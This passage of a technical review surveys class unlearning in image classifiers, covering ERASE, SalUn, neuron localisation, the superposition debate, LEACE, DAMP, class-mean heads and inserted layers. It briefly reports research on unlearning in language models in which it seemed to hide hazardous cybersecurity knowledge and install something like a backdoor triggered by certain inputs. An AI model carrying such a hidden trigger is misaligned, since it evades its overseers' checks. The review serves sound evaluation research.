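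ERASE worked better on some datasets than on others. The 28.53% is an average with a standard deviation of almost 18 points. On brain recordings of epileptic seizures, accuracy on the forgotten subclass fell only from 97.13% to 71.09%.

Subtracting the siblings' pattern helps keep them correctly labelled. In a test on cockroaches, which belong to an insect superclass, the network labelled a mantis as a feline without this subtraction. This suggests the method should struggle when siblings have nearly the same pattern, as Persians and tabbies might. Adding one pattern and subtracting the other would then mostly cancel out, and whatever remained would push both kinds of cat in the same direction.

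Chakrabarti and Baranwal also prove conditions under which ERASE must succeed. With K superclasses, the most probable label has a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss is at most log K. If the pattern raises a Persian's loss on "cat" above log K, which is about 3.0 for 20 superclasses, the classifier cannot answer "cat". If another cat's loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, "cat" has a probability above one half, so it is the most probable label.

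The guarantee for a Persian picture x is:

loss before + ‖x‖ × (ε_f·τ − ε_r·B) − (L/2) × ‖x‖² × ‖p‖² > log K

Here ‖x‖ and ‖p‖ are the sizes of the picture and the pattern, and τ is the minimum match between the Persian pattern and the way this picture's own loss changes. B limits how much the subtracted pattern can interfere, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. A stronger pattern helps through the middle term, but the last term grows with the square of the pattern's strength, so past some point a stronger pattern weakens the guarantee. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because "cat" can also lose when its probability is 30% if another label has 40%.

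Chakrabarti and Baranwal want the model to behave as if the forgotten data had never existed, but their comparison leaves out a network retrained without the subclass and counts lower accuracy on the forgotten pictures as better. A model therefore scores higher if it stops classifying Persians as cats. Similarly, a method that stopped a network from recognising the sea as an outdoor scene would score well, even though retrained networks still recognise more than 80% of such pictures.

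Chakrabarti and Baranwal call the result functional forgetting, as opposed to structural unlearning, because it changes how the system behaves but leaves what the network has learned in its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the removal by skipping the added pattern, just as they could remove a mask on the output. Chakrabarti and Baranwal acknowledge this, and they have not yet studied repeated or simultaneous requests, such as removing Persian and Siamese cats together.

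## Whether neurons and weights can be matched to a class

An owner who wants to remove the wolf class by editing the network has to decide which parts to change. Localisation is the search for the parts of a network that carry a class. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and training does not label them by class. Methods such as SalUn and SSD select particular weights, but these may not be the ones that carry the class.

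Those parts may be weights or neurons. A neuron is one entry in a layer's output, a number that the layer computes from the previous layer's numbers. (In image networks, a neuron looks for the same pattern at every position in the picture, and many papers call it a unit.)

### What a clear match would be

A neuron would match the wolf class clearly if it responded to wolves and not to other animals, and if removing it stopped the classifier from answering "wolf" without reducing its accuracy on other classes. Researchers test the first condition by recording the neuron's output on many labelled pictures. They test the effect of removing it by setting its output to zero for every picture, called ablation, and measuring accuracy on wolves and on everything else.

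The toy classifier shows how the conditions come apart. Its wolf photograph has features of 2 for muzzle, 1 for fur and 1 for snow. Suppose a dog photograph has 1, 1 and 0. Switching off one feature at a time gives these logits for cat, dog and wolf:

| Feature switched off | Wolf photograph | Dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 4 (wolf) | 1, 2, 1 (dog) |
| Fur | 0, 2, 3 (wolf) | 0, 1, 0 (dog) |
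| Muzzle | 1, 1, 2 (wolf) | 1, 1, 0 (cat or dog) |
| Snow | 1, 3, 2 (dog) | 1, 2, 1 (dog) |

Fur responds to every wolf, but the head gives it the same weight for all three classes, so removing it changes no answer. Muzzle responds more strongly to the wolf than to the dog, and someone looking for a "wolf neuron" would probably choose it. But removing it leaves the wolf correctly classified and makes "dog" and "cat" tie for the dog. Snow is the only feature whose removal stops the answer "wolf" without changing the answer for the dog, and it responds to the background rather than to the wolf.

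### One neuron with several jobs

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" ImageNet classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real classifiers seemed to fall short of this. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron, numbered 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

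Researchers used a program to generate pictures that excite neuron 4e:55 as much as possible. The pictures contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. Switching off 4e:55 to remove cats would presumably also make the classifier somewhat worse at recognising cars.

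After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or failing that some combination of neurons, was understandable. But they wanted strong evidence for such claims. For a family of neurons that detect curves, they offered seven kinds, including generated pictures, real photographs, artificial curves, and a hand-built copy of the detector. Even then, they could not rule out that the neurons also responded to some rare second stimulus. Polysemantic neurons make such work much harder, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them could represent 25 different connections.

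The usual explanation was superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions, or roughly, more concepts than it has neurons. Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts, without superposition. For example, a network could spread three concepts over three neurons so that every neuron responds to all three.

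A small example shows how three concepts can share two neurons. Let the neurons' outputs, which may be negative, be:

- tulip: 1 and 0
- wolf: −0.5 and 0.87
- car: −0.5 and −0.87

These are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. A later layer can detect a wolf by multiplying the first output by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results. A wolf scores about 1, a tulip or a car scores about −0.5, and the layer can ignore anything negative. If a wolf and a car appear together, the outputs add up to −1 and 0, and the wolf and the car each score only 0.5. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely appear together.

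Suppose the owner wants to remove the wolf. Switching off the second neuron leaves wolves and cars with the same outputs, −0.5 and 0, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Switching off the first neuron removes the tulip, while the wolf still scores about 0.75. Switching off either neuron therefore harms another concept, even though the network represents all three clearly.

Classes themselves may not need to share neurons in this way, since ResNet-18 has 512 features and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. A network is more likely to run short of neurons for the many textures, parts and shapes it uses to recognise those classes. Even when there are enough neurons, a class can be spread over many of them.

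### Switching units off in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively to one class are the ones that matter. They scored each neuron by:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's average output for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average output over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on wolves and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons in several image classifiers and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much the networks' overall performance dropped.

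Overall performance is the wrong measure for class removal, although many readers took this result as evidence against class-specific neurons. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a neuron reduced accuracy on one class to zero and left the other classes unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The neuron would seem unimportant by this measure, even though it is the kind the owner is looking for.

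In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that removing any one unit barely affected overall accuracy, but found that it could significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes. A unit's selectivity predicted this reduction reasonably well.

The most encouraging result for localisation comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*. They used a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and worked on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much the network's ability to recognise that scene suffered when they switched each one off. They then removed units in groups. For ski resorts, the results were:

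| Units switched off | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts depended on 20 units, about 4% of the layer, and removing them barely affected its overall performance. Bau and colleagues found these units by testing, without first needing to know what any of them responded to.

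The most important of the 20 units responded to things such as snow and mountains, which also appear in other scenes, so the 20 are not "ski resort neurons". The small drop in overall accuracy does not show whether the network got worse at recognising those other scenes. An average loss of 0.7 points over 365 classes could hide a loss of 50 points in each of five classes, and scenes such as ski slopes and snowy mountains would be the first to check. The experiment also measured only the network's answers, so a linear probe might still have detected ski resorts from the other 492 units or from earlier layers, which the ablation did not change.

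### Choosing weights by the size of their slopes

Ablation tests one unit, or one group of units, at a time. SalUn tries to find the right weights in a single step. It computes the slope of the loss on the forget class with respect to every weight, keeps the half of the weights with the largest slopes (ignoring the sign), and freezes the others. It then trains on random labels, changing each weight by:

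new θ = θ − η × m × (slope of L)

The mask lists a number m for each weight, which is 1 if the weight is chosen and 0 if it is frozen. If large slopes mark the weights that carry the wolf class, changing those weights should remove the class more thoroughly than changing other weights.

Habbati and colleagues tested this by varying only the mask, using SalUn's half of the weights, a random half, or all of them. Each run started from the same trained ResNet-18 and used the same random-label loss, learning rate and number of passes. They removed ten classes from each of two datasets, one at a time, with three random seeds.

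To measure what was left, they used a version of Ha and colleagues' five-picture test, counting how many other pictures of the class lay closer to the five pictures' average features than to any other class's. The recovered shares were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's half of the weights | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| A random half | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
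| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's choice of weights made no visible difference. An experiment can miss a difference because it is too small, so Habbati and colleagues tested whether any difference lay within five percentage points. They set this margin in advance, slightly above the variation between repeated runs. All three pairs passed this test.

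The CIFAR-100 column is less informative, since even an untrained network scores 22.4%. Results there also varied so much between classes that the test was inconclusive; a conclusive one would have needed about 40 classes. Linear probes gave clearer results, with accuracy on the forgotten class differing between the masks by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

The result also held for a mask built with a different rule from SalUn's. The weights were ranked by their average squared gradient, the kind of statistic SSD uses, and 93.4% of the CIFAR-10 class was recoverable afterwards.

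#### Why the masks gave the same result

Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to what they call gradient concentration. They squared the slopes for the forget class and summed them for each part of the network. On CIFAR-10, before any mask was applied, the last two of the network's four blocks and the head accounted for about 92% of the total. They argue that the update therefore changes the same late layers whichever weights a mask selects.

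That figure is less striking than it sounds because the same layers hold about 94% of the network's weights, and would have 94% of the total if slopes were the same size everywhere. On CIFAR-100, the share was only 81%, less than the layers' size would predict. The slopes that drive the training, those of the random-label loss, are disproportionately concentrated in the late layers on CIFAR-10, at about 99% of the total. But even a random mask changes mostly late-layer weights, because most of the network's weights are in those layers.

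Their experiment with the last block and the head frozen also limits the explanation, because the network still stopped predicting the class. The location of the update did affect one measure. On CIFAR-100, the five-picture test recovered 59.0% of the class after this early-layer training, compared with 25.5% after SalUn and 67.9% in the original network. The probe's accuracy was almost the same after both kinds of training, at 92.2% and 92.5%. So late updates moved the class away from the position a simple average would give, without making it harder to separate from the other classes.

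#### Whether SalUn picks the same weights for every class

Habbati and colleagues also compared the masks for different classes, to see whether SalUn finds weights specific to each one. They divided the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Two random halves have a quarter of all weights in common and cover three quarters between them, so chance gives 1/3. Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes scored 0.397. The specificity index expresses this as a share of the possible excess over chance:

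(0.397 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.096

The index ranged from 0.09 to 0.11 across both datasets. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the masks overlap heavily and that SalUn would select mostly the same weights for any class.

SalUn does not seem to choose the same weights for every class, since its masks for different classes overlap only slightly more than random masks would. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, while random masks would share 50%. If SalUn always chose the same weights, both the overlap and the index would be 1.

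For the same CIFAR-10 class, SalUn's mask and the one based on squared gradients shared about 91% of their weights. The overlap was still about 80% when the labels on the same pictures were scrambled. With this much overlap, the masks do not look like pure noise. SalUn apparently chooses different weights for different classes, but the choice makes no difference to whether the class can be recovered.

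#### What this means for localisation

The comparison is good evidence against using SalUn's selection rule to remove a class from the representation, but much weaker evidence against localisation in general.

A large slope means that a small change to the weight would alter the loss quickly, which doesn't necessarily mean that the weight carries the class. Half of the network is also a very large target, at more than five million weights. Habbati and colleagues tried masks of 10%, 30% and 70% on three classes and saw no consistent advantage for SalUn's choice. But even the 10% mask covers over a million weights, while Bau and colleagues found their effect in 20 units.

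The loss matters too, because training on random labels stops correcting the network once its answers match those labels. Finding the right weights is not enough if the training objective is unsuitable, and here every mask was used with the same objective, which was to change the network's answer. Habbati and colleagues similarly conclude that a better method would have to change what training optimises rather than which weights it updates. They also note that they tested only one kind of network on small images, and that transformers may behave differently.

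### Did researchers misread InceptionV1?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected superposition, arguing that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the original evidence for superposition, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

The argument about image classifiers rests partly on an old example from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature wherever it had room, for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing was being stored there. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata doesn't know of one.

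In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In an experiment, Cammarata trained versions with the kind of architectural changes that engineers now use to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In these versions, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that superposition isn't simply the result of too few neurons, since the changes removed it without adding any.

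Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all readable, but the neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network has several more specific ones. A small network may therefore have a readable cat neuron but no Persian cat neuron to switch off.

Recursive generalization, as Cammarata calls it, could explain the seemingly messy neurons of the original architecture. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" in text came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might well call it polysemantic.

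*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is an informal essay that puts forward a working hypothesis, and calling a neuron "easy to interpret" is a judgement about what it responds to. The experiment is strong evidence that polysemantic neurons are not inevitable, but it is less useful to the owner of an existing classifier.

 

That owner would have to train a new network to benefit from the cleaner architecture, and could then leave the wolves out of the training data. The changes are more useful to someone who is about to train a classifier and expects removal requests later.

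Older networks may also remain hard to read neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are the combinations of neurons along which a layer's outputs vary most. This is consistent with Cammarata, who blames older architectures for much of the difficulty, but how well neurons can be matched to a class can depend on the network.

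### Neurons in language models

Most of the new evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The neurons studied are in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with other layers. A language model has no wolf label to remove, so these results apply to class removal only by analogy.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference, but Cammarata also warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an output can be and still need explaining.

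In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in those experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that dominated the others. Others were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

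They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong outputs with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

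Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, where John is the author of the fourth. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

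In the same work, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which makes deletion harder. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was readable but not in one place. How widely the neurons are spread varies with the task, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task.

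#### Objections from November 2026

The replies on the forum LessWrong mostly question how widely these results apply. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire model also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai counted a sub-network that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

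Even if a model uses 286,000 neurons that are all perfectly readable, their number is a problem for removing a class, because someone has to work out which of them carry information about that class.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The point carries over to image classifiers. A neuron that seems to respond only to wolves in ordinary photographs might also respond to something in X-rays or cartoons, and an owner who switched it off would find out later.

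Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects little superposition in the neurons, partly because the interference would be too great, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. If that is right, a model can have little superposition in its neurons and still pass concepts between layers in overlapping form. It would then be easier to interpret the neurons than to remove a concept from the representation.

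### From a readable neuron to a removable class

Even if an owner can find neurons that respond to wolves and drive the answer "wolf", switching them off removes the class only if nothing else in the network encodes it. With the snow feature switched off, the toy classifier labels the wolf "dog", but the muzzle feature is still 2 for the wolf and 1 for the dog. A probe could separate the two animals on that feature alone, and a new wolf row in the head could use it.

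There is tentative evidence from language models that this happens in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One plausible reason is that some of the relevant information lay outside the selected neurons.

Readable neurons may be more useful for checking a removal than for performing it. Shone and Dunlap used them to study how unlearning methods hide a language model's hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. In some cases, unlearning seemed to have installed something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears.

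Researchers could test fairly directly whether readability helps with removal in image classifiers. They could take one of the cleaned-up versions of InceptionV1, switch off every neuron that responds to wolves, and train a linear probe on the remaining features. They would again compare the result with a probe on a network retrained without wolves.

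## Removing a class from the internal representation

An owner who cannot find neurons for wolves can still use labelled pictures to locate wolves in the representation. Some methods then project out a direction, deleting one weighted combination of features. Others train the network, or an extra layer, towards a goal that the head cannot meet by itself. Neither approach requires knowing what a feature responds to.

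A direction can combine any mix of neurons, so projection doesn't need each neuron to represent only one thing. Superposition would still be a problem, because deleting one of several overlapping directions also changes the others.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose a network represents each picture with two features, whose average values are (3, 1) for dogs, (3, 3) for wolves and (0, 1) for cats. If dogs and cats are equally common, the average for non-wolves is (1.5, 1). Subtracting this from the wolf average gives (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. Dividing by this length gives the wolf-versus-rest direction, u = (0.6, 0.8).

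Projection subtracts whatever part of a picture's features lies along u:

new x = x − (x·u)·u

For the average wolf, x·u is 3×0.6 + 3×0.8 = 4.2, so its new position is (3 − 2.52, 3 − 3.36), or (0.48, −0.36). The average non-wolf moves to the same point.

Deleting u also moves the dogs and cats, and the distance between their averages shrinks from 3 to 2.4. They differed only in the first feature, and u has a component along that feature, so deleting u removes some of that difference.

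### What equal means guarantee

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every class has the same mean features, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. They also proved that this guarantee holds only if the means are equal.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for wolves equals its score for the wolves' average representation. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. If wolves and non-wolves have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, so the classifier does no better than it would by giving every picture that score.

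The other half of the proof starts from the best constant guess, where the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the class means. If the means differ, some small change to the weights lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear classifier.

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the features least, measured by average squared distance:

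r(x) = x − S⁺·P·S·(x − m)

Here m is the mean of all the pictures' features. S rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the wolf direction in the rescaled space, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a single class, LEACE and plain projection move pictures along the same line but by different amounts.

If the three animals are equally common and every picture sits at its class average, the results are:

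| | Original | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (1.44, −1.08) | (3.5, 1.67) |
| Wolf | (3, 3) | (0.48, −0.36) | (2, 1.67) |
| Cat | (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0.5, 1.67) |
| Distance from dog to cat | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |

LEACE uses only the second feature to calculate how far to move each picture, because the first adds no information once the second is known. Dogs and cats have the same second feature, so they move by the same amount and stay 3 apart, though real classes rarely match in this way.

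In both edited columns, the wolf lies exactly halfway between the dog and the cat. A linear classifier with only the labels "wolf" and "not wolf" cannot use this, but one with a label for each animal can. After LEACE, for example, it labels all three animals correctly if it scores wolf as 0, dog as the first feature minus 2.75, and cat as 1.25 minus the first feature.

Making the mean representation of wolves equal to the mean of everything else does not protect against the probes that Gao and colleagues used, which choose among all the classes at once. Protecting against those probes would require giving every class the same mean, and then no linear head could separate dogs from cats either.

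### Editing the weights at several depths

LEACE edits the features as they pass through the network, so anyone with the weights can skip it. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) instead build projections into the weights. Their method, DAMP, divides the network into five stages and does the following at each one:

1. Average the stage's output over the pictures of each class.
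2. Subtract from the wolf average whatever a weighted sum of the retain-class averages can reproduce. Scale the remainder to length 1 and call it q.
3. Train a linear probe to tell wolves from the rest at this stage, and record its accuracy a on pictures not used to train it.
4. Set the strength α to (2a − 1) × ℓ/5, where ℓ is the number of the stage.
5. Replace the next layer's weights W with W·(I − α·q·qᵀ), which makes that layer respond less to q.

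If the probe at stage four is right 95% of the time, α is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the next layer keeps 28% of its response to q. At stage one, α can be at most 0.2, because early layers detect simple patterns that all the classes share.

The second step protects the retain classes. Since q is at right angles to all their averages, an edited layer gives the same output for the average dog as before, as long as its input hasn't changed. This step also limits what the method removes. In the two-feature example, the dog average plus twice the cat average equals the wolf average, (3, 3), so nothing is left over and DAMP would not change the model.

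If the example had a third feature that averaged 2 for wolves and 0 for dogs and cats, DAMP would find it and could delete it completely, but wolves would still average 3 on the second feature and dogs 1. So DAMP removes what is unique to the forget class without making that class's mean equal to the other classes' means.

Hatami and colleagues report an accuracy of 0% on the forget classes in nearly every test. The effect on the retain classes depended on the network:

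| Network and removal | Original | Retrained | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one CIFAR-10 class | 84.80% | 85.96% | 86.20% |
| ResNet-18, one CIFAR-100 class | 59.65% | 59.05% | 59.34% |
| ResNet-18, ten Tiny-ImageNet classes | 53.34% | 53.15% | 52.12% |
| Five-layer network, one Tiny-ImageNet class | 54.92% | 54.85% | 50.38% |
| Five-layer network, ten Tiny-ImageNet classes | 54.78% | 54.69% | 34.68% |

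The result in the last row may be due to the network having too few features. The five-layer network has only 128 features before its head, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so the retain-class averages can reproduce most of what distinguishes any forget class.

Masking would also score 0%, so the case for DAMP depends on its effect inside the network. Hatami and colleagues measured this with a selectivity score, which is the drop in a probe's ability to detect the forget class minus the drop in a second probe's accuracy on the retain classes. In their plots, DAMP comes closer to the retrained network than the other methods. They also compared how similar the network's features were for different classes, and again found DAMP closer to retraining.

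Two details weaken the case. The layer after stage five is the head, so the strongest edit falls on the one layer that can hide a class without changing the features. Hatami and colleagues also say the strength rule has no settings to tune, but they raised α by hand in some experiments, adding 3.0 to every α for a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. An α of 1 deletes the response to q, and a larger α reverses it. With α between 3 and 4, each edited layer responds to q with the opposite sign and two to three times the original strength. This no longer removes the direction, and it could work by pushing the class's score down.

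In another test, they removed nine CIFAR-10 classes from the five-layer network one after another. DAMP kept average accuracy on the removed classes at 0.1% or below throughout. With random relabelling, the average was 44.5% after the second removal and 78.0% after the ninth. The second class was at 0% after its removal, so the first must have returned to 89%. Such a complete recovery suggests that the second round trained on the first class with its true label again, which would make the comparison unfair to relabelling.

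### Tying the head to the features

Random relabelling hides a class mostly by turning its row in the head away from its features. Gao and colleagues propose a head that cannot do this. They replace each row with the current average features of its class and update the averages as training proceeds:

W = [μ_cat, μ_dog, μ_wolf]ᵀ

As long as wolf examples form their own cluster, the wolf row of the output weight matrix points toward that cluster, and the classifier will usually still predict "wolf". Training can lower the wolf score only by changing the features.

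Gao and colleagues combined this class-mean head with five existing methods. Four of them appeared earlier: random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and NegGrad+. The fifth, UNSIR, generates noise designed to maximise the network's error on the forget class, trains on it to damage the class, and then repairs the network with retain-class pictures. For one CIFAR-10 class, the results were:

| Method | Forget accuracy, ordinary head | Forget accuracy, class-mean head | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, class-mean head | Retained accuracy, class-mean head |
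|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 80.70% | 92.49% | 85.71% | 94.27% |
| SalUn | 0% | 78.07% | 92.57% | 84.68% | 94.33% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 54.50% | 67.09% | 68.02% | 91.87% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33.78% | 74.79% | 60.68% | 92.51% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 12.91% | 85.29% | 31.16% | 91.79% |

After random relabelling, the network still classified 80.70% of the forget-class examples correctly. The class-mean head shows at the output that relabelling failed, but does little to fix the problem.

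For someone trying to remove a capability, UNSIR gives the most encouraging probe result in the comparison. Its probe accuracy is 31.16%, well below the 77.35% of a network retrained without the class, and retained accuracy fell only from 93.98% to 91.79%. Accuracy on the removed class is still 12.91% at the output, but an owner could mask the label to deal with that.

The class-mean versions do not always leave less of the class in the features than retraining does, although Gao and colleagues write that they do so "consistently". On CIFAR-10, a probe recognised 77.35% of the forgotten pictures in the retrained network, and more after random labels and SalUn. When the researchers removed 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, the probe recognised 30.36% in the retrained network, 23.02% after UNSIR, and between 36.58% and 54.28% after the other four methods.

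Accuracy on the retained classes also falls more on harder data. With one Tiny-ImageNet class removed, UNSIR's accuracy on the retained classes was 60.81% with the class-mean head and 64.66% with an ordinary one, compared with 65.27% for the original network. All these tests used linear probes or the nearest class mean, so a more flexible classifier might still find more information about the removed class.

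### Adding a layer to a frozen network

Changing a whole feature extractor is slow, and it can damage the retain classes. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave it alone and insert a small trained layer f between the extractor and the head. They start from information theory. The new layer should lose no information about retain pictures and keep none about forget pictures. Neither quantity can be computed directly, so they derive upper bounds, which reduce to squared distances:

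L_r = ½ × average of ‖z − f(z)‖², over retain pictures

L_f = ½ × average of ‖z′ − f(z)‖², over forget pictures z and pictures z′ of every class

L = L_r + β·L_f

Here z and z′ are features from the frozen extractor. The first term keeps retain pictures where they are. The second pulls each forget picture towards all the pictures, and so towards their mean, which is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The weight β is 0.001.

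A second version needs no pictures from the retained classes. Almudévar and Ortega use the rows of the head's weight matrix in their place, because neural collapse brings each row close to the mean features of its class.

| Removal | Original, retained | New layer, retained | New layer, forgotten | No retain pictures, retained | No retain pictures, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CIFAR-10 class | 93.1% | 93.5% | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.0% |
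| 5 CIFAR-100 classes | 73.8% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 69.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 Tiny-ImageNet classes | 59.7% | 58.7% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 0.5% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the first version was 233 times faster than retraining and the second 757 times faster.

Forgotten pictures can match the whole dataset's average and still be distinguishable from the rest, contrary to what Almudévar and Ortega suggest. In the two-feature example, the mean of all the pictures is (2, 1.67). A layer that moves wolves there and leaves dogs and cats unchanged gives wolves a second feature of 1.67, while dogs and cats still have 1. A probe could use that difference to identify wolves. In a network with tight clusters, few other pictures lie near the overall mean, so a wolf could be identified by its position alone.

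The paper also shows a small network with six classes and only two features, in which the forgotten cluster merges with its neighbours. A network with hundreds of features has many more dimensions in which the cluster can stay separate.

*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents LOFT, which also freezes the network but inserts a projection onto a smaller set of directions. LOFT searches for directions that keep as much as possible of the variation among retain pictures and as little as possible of the variation among forget pictures. It needs only a summary of how the features vary together in each group, which the owner can compute in one pass.

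LOFT removed four of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes from a transformer by keeping 250 of 768 dimensions. Accuracy on new pictures from those four classes fell from 74.83% to 0.50%, while accuracy on the remaining classes hardly changed, from 74.54% to 74.27%. The search took 0.24 seconds once the features were ready.

LOFT did worse on ImageNet. Removing one class from a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on the other 999 from 76.15% to 69.40% for new pictures, but raised it from 77.92% to 79.96% for training pictures. The projection had apparently overfitted the training pictures. Fang and colleagues still rank LOFT first, based on its average difference from the retrained network across four accuracy measures, but almost seven points is a large loss of accuracy for removing one class.

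Neither added layer changes the extractor, so the original features still encode the forgotten data, as Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge. They say their method protects only against someone who can query the model but not access its internals. They suggest training the extractor itself with the same losses, which would also protect against someone with that access but lose much of the method's speed.

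### Classifiers that draw curved boundaries

The LEACE theorem covers only linear classifiers. In the two-feature example, a nonlinear classifier could still identify the wolves after LEACE by predicting "wolf" whenever the first feature is between 1.25 and 2.75.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested how much this matters. They used LEACE to remove attributes such as high cheekbones from the features that four vision networks produced for photographs of celebrities' faces. They then trained classifiers to recover each attribute and measured the classifiers' AUROC, the chance that a random picture with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

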